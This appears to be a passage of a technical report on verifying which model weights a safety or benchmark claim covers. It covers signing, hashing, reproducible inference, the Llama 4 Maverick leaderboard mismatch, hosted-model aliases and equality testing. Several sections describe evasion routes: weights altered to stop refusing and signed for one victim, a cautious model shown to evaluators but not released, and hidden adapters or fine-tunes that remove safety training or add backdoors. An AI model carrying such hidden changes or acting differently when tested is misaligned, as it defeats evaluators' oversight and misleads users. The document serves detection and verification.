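Publishers can sign with a key or certificate they already have, but the program uses Sigstore by default, an OpenSSF project for signing open-source software. With Sigstore, publishers do not have to protect a private key for years. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the publisher's program creates a new key pair, and the publisher logs in with an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and typically expires after about ten minutes.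 The program signs, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, and gets back an inclusion proof, after which it no longer needs the private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires because the publisher stores the certificate and inclusion proof with the model.

The log protects users from a split-view attack, in which different people get different "official" files. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of Tern's developer and signs a second set of weights, altered so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. The attacker also breaks into the site that hosts Tern and makes it send the altered weights to one hospital and the real ones to everyone else. Both sets have valid signatures, so the hospital's check passes and nobody else notices. With Sigstore, the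 hospital's program also requires an inclusion proof, so the attacker has to enter the second signature in a public log, where the developer can find it.

The developer could also be the attacker, and give evaluators a model that behaves cautiously while releasing different weights to the public. The log would contain both signatures. If the evaluators published the hash of the weights they tested, anyone who downloaded the public version could see that its hash was different.

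Public logging makes split-view attacks detectable but doesn't prevent them, although Google wrote at the launch of version 1.0 that it makes them impossible. To detect one, somebody has to read the log and be able to tell a second set of files for the same version from an ordinary update. Readers also have to compare the log's roots with each other, in case its operator is dishonest.

Sigstore signs with ECDSA P-256 by default. This is one of the schemes that have been in doubt since the NSA's warning of December 2026, so publishers may have to re-sign existing manifests with a newer scheme.

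### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions check the signature against NVIDIA's own certificate, downloaded from the same catalogue, without consulting a public log. The check detects tampering after NVIDIA signed the files, but it would not reveal a second set of files that someone with NVIDIA's key had signed for a single customer. It also cannot show what happened to the files before they reached NVIDIA. The signature on NVIDIA's example, Meta's Llama 3.1, shows that NVIDIA published the files but not that they match Meta's release.

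OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model during upload. It signed under the uploader's Kaggle identity and recorded the signature in Sigstore's log. This requires no extra work from uploaders, but Kaggle is the one that confirms their identities. An attacker who controlled the site could therefore sign in anyone's name, although the forged signatures would appear in the log.

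Model signing was rare elsewhere when researchers last counted. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with a personal key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on the site used this option. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of OMS signatures for 2026. Such a count would overstate how well signatures protect users, since many people run quantized copies that the original signature does not cover.

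### The cost of hashing

The cost of computing the hashes is unlikely to be what holds publishers back. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the program on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

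Signing added about half a second to each. The 70B model took far longer than the 8B model because its files did not fit in memory, so the machine had to wait for the disk. At the speed recorded for the largest model, about 1.2 GB per second, hashing Tern's 140 GB would take two minutes.

SHA-256 has to work through a file from start to end, which normally keeps only one processor busy. To use more of them, the program can cut a large file into chunks of 1 GB, hash the chunks in parallel and then hash the list of results:

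$$H(H(C_1) \,\|\, H(C_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(C_n))$$

As with IPFS, the result depends on the size of the chunks, so anyone who checks the hash needs to know it.

A company may want to check a model every time it is loaded, in case someone has tampered with the stored copy. This is awkward on fast servers, which can copy weights from disk to the memory of the GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large models) without involving the main processor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore hashes the weights on the GPU. Thousands of small tasks each hash a block of 8,192 bytes, and others combine the results into a Merkle tree.

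With SHA-3, a newer hash function, the Merkle tree method was up to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. With SHA-256, it was 1.1 to 30 times faster on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison was with software that hashes a model from start to end. The advantage would probably be much smaller over the parallel method of Meiklejohn and colleagues, which hashed a 14 GB model in 0.88 seconds when the files were already in memory. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested has 1.6 billion parameters, while Tern has 70 billion. A Merkle root computed on the GPU also differs from the file hashes in an OMS manifest, so the publisher would have to sign it separately.

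### Signed claims about tests

A signed manifest shows who published a model's files, but not how the model behaves. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group with people from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Anthropic and other companies, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that producers also attach signed claims to models, and eventually to datasets and other artifacts. One type of claim would cover a model's hash, a second how and from what the producer made it, and a third any other property, such as a benchmark score. Tern's refusal rate would fall under the third type.

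Each claim identifies its signer, so users can decide whom to believe and, if a claim turns out to be false, whom to stop trusting. Outsiders can sign claims too, so an independent evaluator could publish the refusal rate it measured for the same weights. CoSAI also advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. If the developer logged an early signature, it would be especially useful for safety tests, because it would commit the developer to specific weights before anyone knew the results.

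No model-signing format in general use carries evaluation results as signed claims yet. OMS has an optional section for extra information, but *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) says support for it is still to come. Google also listed signed model cards and evaluation results as future work. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none cryptographically signs its results.

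Some research prototypes use signed hashes to link a model to its performance figures or test results. The platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) trains a model and signs a record containing the hashes of the model, the dataset and a file of performance figures. Users can check that they have the right file, but they have to trust the platform, which signs everything with a single key. *Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closer to a signed test result. Its prototype runs the test inside secure hardware, which signs the results together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

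A developer who does not want to wait could put a record like Tern's in the model folder before signing. The manifest would cover it like any other file. Programs would not recognize it as a safety claim, but people could read it and check its hashes.

### Proving what was not in the training data

Suppose Tern's developer also claims that test set T was not in the training data, so Tern could not have memorized the right responses. The developer has to show that T's documents are absent from the training data without revealing that data. An ordinary inclusion proof can't do this because it only shows that a document is present.

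Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a Merkle tree in which every possible document has a fixed position. The position depends on a secret key, so outsiders cannot work it out, but the developer can prove it is correct without revealing the key. The developer puts a salted hash of each training document at its position and publishes the root. To show that a test request is absent from the training data, the developer proves which position it would have and that the position is empty. Building the tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

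These proofs concern exact bytes, so a request with one extra comma would count as absent. More seriously, the developer could leave documents out of the tree and still train on them. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator could inspect the training or that secure hardware could build the tree. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would also work in principle, but no existing system could produce one for a large model with a reasonable amount of computation.

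### Running the test again

A manifest covers a model's stored files but not its answers, as Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. When the weights are public, though, an outsider can verify them and rerun the published test. If the rerun gave exactly the recorded answers, it would close the largest gap in Tern's tree. The outsider could hash the new answers with the developer's salts, compare the result with the transcripts root, and know that those weights produce those transcripts.

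The answers usually differ, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling randomly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Rounding also explains why Liu and Tsai got different quantized files from the same weights on two kinds of processor. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

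A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts together, and how it does this often depends on the batch, the group of requests a server processes at the same time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of differing answers. The type and number of GPUs also matter, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *DiFR* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, other people's requests can affect which ones a token goes through.

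Most of these differences are too small to affect the text, but even a tiny one can change it when two tokens have almost the same score. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt repeatedly on the same type of GPU, with no other requests in the batch. In one case, a token's score at step 280 changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible change for a number of this size in BF16, a common 16-bit format. This reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the text. The cause was one software library, and the answers became identical when the researchers turned it off. In a separate experiment, they changed only the other requests in the batch, and ordinary batching produced the same text in 52.59% of comparisons.

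A test result can stay the same even when the text changes. Qi and colleagues also gave a model 188 requests that required a call to a software function, and the call changed in only two when the batch changed. Refusals are probably similar, since an answer can be reworded and still be a refusal. An outsider can therefore check Tern's 97% approximately with ordinary software. Matching the transcripts root is much harder, because a single different token anywhere in 1,000 answers changes it.

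That requires deterministic inference, which means running the model so that the same request always gives the same answer. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab released GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a model with 8 billion parameters using these routines gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

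On a shared server, this also slows down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Qi and colleagues found a faster method, which keeps the ordinary routines but gives the protected request a fixed place in a batch of fixed shape. Responses took only 0.5–0.8% longer than with ordinary batching, and the method was more than twice as fast as the deterministic mode of vLLM, another serving program. The contents of the other requests can vary, but the batch size has to stay the same.

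With either approach, an outsider whose GPUs differ from the developer's may still get different text. Calculating with 32-bit numbers makes this less likely, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee identical results. ReproFuse, the method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixes the complete order of additions for each size of calculation, regardless of the GPU. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method, which reads all the weights as 32-bit numbers.

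The slowdown matters to a service with millions of users, but hardly to a test of 1,000 requests. If it were 61.5%, an hour-long test would take 97 minutes. Tern's developer could therefore run the evaluation deterministically and leave its public service as it is. The record would also need to list the type and number of GPUs, the software library versions, the batch size and the deterministic method. If an outsider with the same setup still got a different answer, they could find the first token that differed and compare the scores of the two alternatives. Nearly equal scores would suggest rounding, while a large gap would suggest that the developer had used other weights or settings.

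## Llama 4 Maverick: a leaderboard score from an unreleased fine-tune

Rerunning a test can verify a developer's claim only if the developer released the weights it tested. In April 2025 Meta announced a high leaderboard score for one version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, and released the weights of another. Users noticed the mismatch within days, without any hashes, because the two versions wrote so differently. A difference in refusal rates would have been much harder to notice.

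The score came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that an organization called LMArena operates. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that model A beats model B (ignoring ties):

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time.

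### The two versions of Maverick

Meta's announcement gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it second on the Arena leaderboard. Testers soon reported that Maverick behaved very differently there than on other services, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that the reason was in the announcement: the experimental version was a different model, which Meta had not released.

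Meta acknowledged using the experimental version, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the models properly, and denied that the company had trained on test sets. Setup problems may well have made some services worse, but the Arena's copy would have differed from theirs anyway because its weights were different.

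In its defence, Meta had named the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* mentions both points, but found no notice that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

LMArena responded on April 8 by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". The model's answers in these comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

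The drop from 2nd to 32nd was less serious than it sounds. The Decoder noted that many models had nearly equal scores, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Meta had advertised the release with a score that the released weights did not achieve. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

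### Twenty-seven private variants

The experimental version was one of many that Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. To find models that developers were testing in private, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They also combined several sets of Arena data, covering two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

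Most of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They argue that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will look better than one who tests a single model. If the variants' measured scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will be about 1.5σ above the average and the best of 27 about 2σ above.

The size of that gain in points depends on σ, which the two sides dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The first figure would need a σ of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would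 shrink to zero as new votes came in.

An experiment on the real leaderboard was inconclusive. The researchers submitted two copies of the same Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so chance could explain much of the second gap too.

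New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but if a variant really is better at pleasing voters, its advantage lasts and applies only to that variant's weights. This seems to have been the case with Maverick. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental version's place on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues warn more generally that nothing guarantees that the model on the leaderboard is the one a developer offers to customers.

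LMArena also denied favouring large companies, since any developer may test as many variants as its systems can handle. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. LMArena's first reply disappointed Willison because it did not address developers publishing only their best score.

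### The hash that would have exposed the mismatch

Suppose Meta had published a record like Tern's for the score of 1417. The entry that matters is the weights root. The experimental version would have had one root and the downloadable version another, so several groups of people could have found the mismatch on the day of the launch:

| Who | What they would compare |
|---|---|
| Any reader | The root beside the score and the root Meta published with the release |
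| Anyone who downloaded Maverick | The root beside the score and the root of their own files |
| LMArena | The root Meta gave when entering the model and the root of the release |

The second check would take about 11 minutes, because it requires hashing all 402 billion of Maverick's parameters, or about 804 GB at two bytes each. This estimate uses the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for their largest model. The other two checks only require comparing two short strings, and LMArena could have automated its own check. If Meta had also published tensor roots, nobody would have mistaken a change of format for a different model. As it was, readers had to wait about a week for the released version's rank.

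All three checks assume that Meta would have printed the correct root beside the score. If it had instead printed the root of the downloadable weights, everything would have matched. LMArena could not have caught this by hashing if the model ran on Meta's servers. People would still have discovered the mismatch by comparing answers, as they did. But Meta would have had to sign a false statement, which is a bigger step than vaguely describing a model as an "experimental chat version".

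Readers could not have learned anything about the other 26 variants from a correct root beside the score. To make those variants visible, LMArena would have to require a weights root for each private entry and put it in a transparency log before voting began. Readers could then see that a score was the best of 27, even if the developer never released the other 26. Singh and colleagues go further, recommending that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit private tests, for example to three variants per developer at a time.

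### Where a fine-tune can hide

Fine-tuning a model for a test can greatly raise its score on that test. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain on ArenaHard may not carry over to human voters.

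Safety results are no more secure than leaderboard scores. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* that whoever controls the fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training or add a backdoor, and that outsiders who see only the final model struggle to detect this. Tern's 97% refusal rate therefore applies only to the weights the developer tested, not to any fine-tune of them, even one the developer made for a harmless reason.

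A hash can reveal the fine-tune, depending on where the changed weights are. If the developer publishes them, as Meta did with the downloadable Maverick, anyone can hash them and see that they are not the weights the report describes.

If the developer keeps the changed weights on its own servers, outsiders can't hash them. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this only after others had discovered it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees.

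Cursor had permission to use the model. Moonshot publicly congratulated the company and described an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and that the additional training made its benchmark results differ from those of Kimi K2.5. For the same reason, a refusal rate measured on Kimi K2.5 would not describe Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor later described the training in a paper and used Kimi's weights again for Composer 2.5.

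Publishing a weights root for Composer 2 would not have revealed its connection to Kimi, because the root would have differed from Kimi's just as the root of a model trained from scratch would. A record needs a separate line for the base model's weights root, and Cursor would have had to fill it in honestly. Without that line, outsiders have to look for signs of the base model in the model's answers or use statistical tests.

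An adapter is harder to catch because it leaves the base weights alone. A common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose one of Tern's matrices has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two together have 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% as many. The developer can store A and B in a separate file, and the server can combine them with W as it runs the model.

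Adding an adapter leaves Tern's 28 shards unchanged. Their Merkle root still begins a41f09c2, and every inclusion proof for a 4 KB block still passes. The signature on the model's folder also passes if the adapter is stored elsewhere. But the model that answers users may refuse far fewer requests than the one described in the report.

The record for Tern has no entry for adapters, so nothing in it would look wrong. It should list the hash of each adapter, or "none" if there were none. Someone who has the weights can then rerun the test with the listed adapters, and a result far from 97% would suggest that the developer had used an unlisted one. For a hosted model, readers have to trust the developer that "none" is true. If the developer merges the adapter into the base by saving W′ in place of W, the shards and their root change.

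### How far did the weights move?

Two different weights roots do not show whether the developer made a small correction or retrained half the model. An obvious alternative is to measure the distance between the two sets of weights, by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^2}$$

Measuring the distance between two models' weights requires access to both, and the distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Reordering and rescaling a model's parameters can make the distance large without affecting the model's outputs (*FNF*, 2026). Conversely, a tiny change can reverse an answer, as Liu and Tsai's edit did. Sometimes the distance can't be computed because the weights no longer match one to one. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B, for example, started from the weights of Mistral-7B and increased the number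 of layers from 32 to 48.

Distance is more useful for checking what a developer says it did. If Tern's developer says it only applied a small adapter, an auditor could check that the change is no larger or more complicated than such an adapter could produce. Shang and colleagues designed zero-knowledge proofs that let the auditor check this without seeing either set of weights. The developer commits to both sets and proves that the change stays within a limit on distance, number of changed weights, or rank. In the LoRA example, the rank is at most eight because B has eight columns.

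For the rank limit, the developer writes the change as a sum of eight products, each a column times a row, and commits to those too. The change and the sum can each be expressed as a polynomial. The auditor picks a random point and checks that the two polynomials have the same value there. If the real change has a higher rank, the polynomials differ, and for matrices up to 4,096 numbers wide, the probability that they agree at the random point is below $2^{-243}$.

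The proof for distance is much weaker than its theorem implies. It adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times, and accepts if every total stays below a threshold. For a distance limit of 1 and an error rate of 1%, the paper's formulas give 19 repetitions and a threshold of 4.06. According to the theorem, a change 34% over the limit should then fail 99% of the time. But if that change is spread over many weights, the totals roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.34, so all 19 stay below the threshold about 95% of the time. The change would have to be more than three times the limit to fail 99% of the time.

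Shang and colleagues tested their system on artificial data and on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. They say that a change within the limits can be harmful, so someone still has to test the fine-tuned model.

### A commitment that keeps some of the geometry

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a different kind of commitment to weights, as part of a system for showing which data went into a training run. For each weight matrix θ, the system has a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns, which are at right angles to each other and have length 1. After every training step it does the following:

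1. It computes the product θQ, a much smaller matrix called a projection.
2. It hashes the projections of all the matrices and combines the results into one hash.
3. It adds that hash to a signed chain, along with hashes of the training data for the step.
4. It selects some steps at random, 1% of them in most of the tests, runs them again from the same starting point and compares the results.

A projection keeps some information about distance that an ordinary hash destroys. Take a row of only four weights and a matrix Q with two columns:

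$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a fine-tune raises the first weight by 0.2, each of the two projected numbers rises by 0.1. The squares of those changes add up to 0.02. Since Q reduced four numbers to two, we multiply by 4/2 to get 0.04, and the square root is 0.2, the true distance. The result is exact here, but with a random Q the estimated squared distance is right only on average.

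Some changes to the weights don't affect the projection. If the fine-tune raises the first weight by 0.2 and lowers the third by 0.2, both projected numbers stay the same. Two weights are enough here because the first and third rows of Q are identical, which practically never happens with random numbers. With a random Q of l columns, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. For one of Tern's rows of 8,192 weights and a projection 1% as wide, that means at least 83 weights. Someone cheating therefore has to alter many weights, which makes spot checks of individual weights more likely to find the change.

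However, the system hashes the projections before it records them, which destroys the distances, so the published values can only match or fail to match. To let outsiders estimate how far a fine-tune had moved, a developer would have to publish the projections themselves or show them to an auditor, which would reveal some information about the weights. Liu and Sharma call their commitment "quasi-geometric" and use it to detect swapped weights, not to report distances.

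The signed chain may be more useful for safety claims than the distances. It begins with a known set of weights, which the person checking must have, and covers every step from there to the finished model. A chain for Composer 2 would have started with Kimi K2.5, so Cursor could not have left the base model out. The chain would also make secret extra training risky. If the developer added 300 undeclared steps, and rerunning a step always exposed the cheating, the chance of escaping detection would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A developer who designed the changes to be invisible in the projections would have a better chance.

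In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected nearly all changes to the training data that were large enough to poison a model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, recording a run added at most 19% to its time and 11% to its memory use. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a small model's behaviour while keeping its projections the same, and the system detected every attempt.

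The practical version depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computers and hides its secret keys by scrambling its code. A developer who extracted the keys could forge the whole chain. An AI agent tried for eight hours to produce a false record and failed, but the system has not had a professional security audit. It would also have to work on much larger models, since Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest model tested.

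## Hosted models whose names stay the same while their contents change

The two versions of Maverick had different names, but a company that runs a hosted model can replace the model and keep the name. A safety report that cites only the name may then seem to describe the replacement, even if nobody tested it.

### How a name leads to a model

Programs that use a hosted model send a model name with every request, and the provider matches that name to a running model. A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives two names for GPT-5.5, one of which leads to the other:

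```
gpt-5.5                      alias
  gpt-5.5-2026-04-23         dated snapshot
    weights and precision    \
    serving software          }  OpenAI's choice, hidden from users
    hardware                 /
```

An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time, like a Git branch. A dated snapshot name is supposed to always refer to the same version, but the provider still chooses the numerical precision of the weights and the software and chips that run them. Two servers can therefore run a model under the same dated name and behave slightly differently.

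Some models have no dated name. In the same list, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol", and neither name includes a date, so a report on that model cannot cite a more exact one.

The alias "chat-latest" shows how quickly a result can go out of date. OpenAI introduced it on May 5 and updated the model behind it on May 28, June 24 and August 6 (*Changelog*, 2026), so the first three versions each lasted about three to six weeks. In June the alias pointed to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by August it pointed to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI discloses these changes and advises developers to use other names in finished products.

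Changes also happen under more specific names. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by improving its serving software, and said the weights were the same. In a record like Tern's, the weights root would still match but the hash of the inference code would not. In March OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers the model can use. OpenAI wrote in the changelog that some results might improve and that developers did not need to do anything. But a test of how GPT-5.4 responds to dangerous images could have given different results before and after the fix.

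A model name that includes a date can also be redirected to a different model. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous preview's name, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", to it. Google presented this as a convenience, since developers got the better model without changing their code, but anyone repeating a test from March would have tested the wrong model. According to *AI Model Tracker*, an unofficial list, OpenAI planned to retire the dated name "gpt-4-0314" on March 26, 2026 and route requests for it to GPT-4.1.

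A report that cites an endpoint identifies the name a model was served under, not the exact model tested, and an outside tester can add only the date of the test.

### OpenAI's update of October 2026

OpenAI released its mid-priced and low-priced models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22 through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to access a model (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Fifteen days later, OpenAI published a new safety report labelled "October 2026 update" (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*) and began giving ChatGPT users new versions of both models.

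The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) describes who got which model:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, paid plans | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, October version |
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Free and Go plans | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna, October version |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | Existing models | No change |

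For people chatting with ChatGPT, the name changed along with the model. But "GPT-6 Sol" and "GPT-6 Luna" each referred to both a September version and an October version, and the safety report compares the two versions. In a test where an attacker adapts over several turns, both October models resisted the attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. They did slightly worse than their September counterparts, although the margins of error mostly overlapped.

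That gap may be chance, but replacing a model can change a safety score a lot. The report also tests whether a model lets users under 18 become emotionally dependent on it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927, and GPT-6 Luna, which replaced it for free users, scored 0.734.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a second report and putting the month in its title. But someone who reads elsewhere that "GPT-6 Sol" passed a test still cannot tell which version it was. A weights root in each report would have let readers tell the versions apart and see whether the weights had changed or only the settings around them.

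At one point, OpenAI ran two versions of a model under one name. 9to5Mac reported that a revised GPT-5.6 Sol would answer ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Work and Codex kept the existing version. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on May 28 without renaming it (OpenAI, 2026).

Other updates get a new name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls that model an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) give it a separate API name, "gpt-6.1-sol", from September 29. OpenAI renames only some of the models it improves, so outsiders cannot infer from an unchanged name that the model is unchanged.

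### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the best-known study of a changing hosted model, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites changes of up to 60% on that test. Many people took the 2023 study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

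Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the original test contained only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Always answering "prime" scores 100% on such a test and always answering "not prime" scores zero, but both would score 50% if half the numbers were composite. The test showed that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

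A refusal rate measures behavior, so a change in behavior alone can make a safety claim based on it wrong. If Tern started answering requests it used to refuse, the 97% figure would be wrong even if Tern were as capable as before.

### Open weights on other companies' servers

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because the models are too large for their own computers. They can download the original weights and check the signature, but they cannot hash what the hosting company has loaded. Quantized weights need less memory and are cheaper to run, so the company has a reason to use them, and it may not tell its customers.

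*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a way to check a hosted model from its answers alone. The auditor collects one sample of answers from the original weights and another from the endpoint, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both could have come from the same model.

The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then compares the average number of matches within each sample with the average between the samples:

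$$D = \text{matches within reference} + \text{matches within endpoint} - 2 \times \text{matches between}$$

D estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, and it should be near zero if the models are the same. Take a prompt about the weather, with two answers from each source and each word counted as one token:

| Reference weights | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| warm and sunny | cold and wet |
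| warm and dry | cold and dry |

The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs with one answer from each source have 1, 1, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 1.25. That gives D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

To judge whether 1.5 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples and computes D again. Here the other two ways to split the four answers into pairs give 0 and −1.5. The real split gives the highest value, but with only three splits, that would happen a third of the time by chance. Hundreds of answers allow many more splits, so the auditor can reject the endpoint if, say, fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one.

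Counting matches works better than looking for identical answers, because long answers are almost never identical. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, using up to 50 tokens per answer. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

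The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps on either Wikipedia text or computer code, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

Commercial endpoints often return plain text without showing where one token ends and the next begins. The auditor then has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. Gao and colleagues measured how often it noticed various replacements for Llama 3.1 8B under these conditions:

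| Replacement | Power |
|---|---|
| The same model with 4-bit weights | 100% |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini, from other developers | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous generation | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model with 8-bit weights | 7% |

The last figure is hardly better than guessing, since an unchanged model would also fail 5% of the time.

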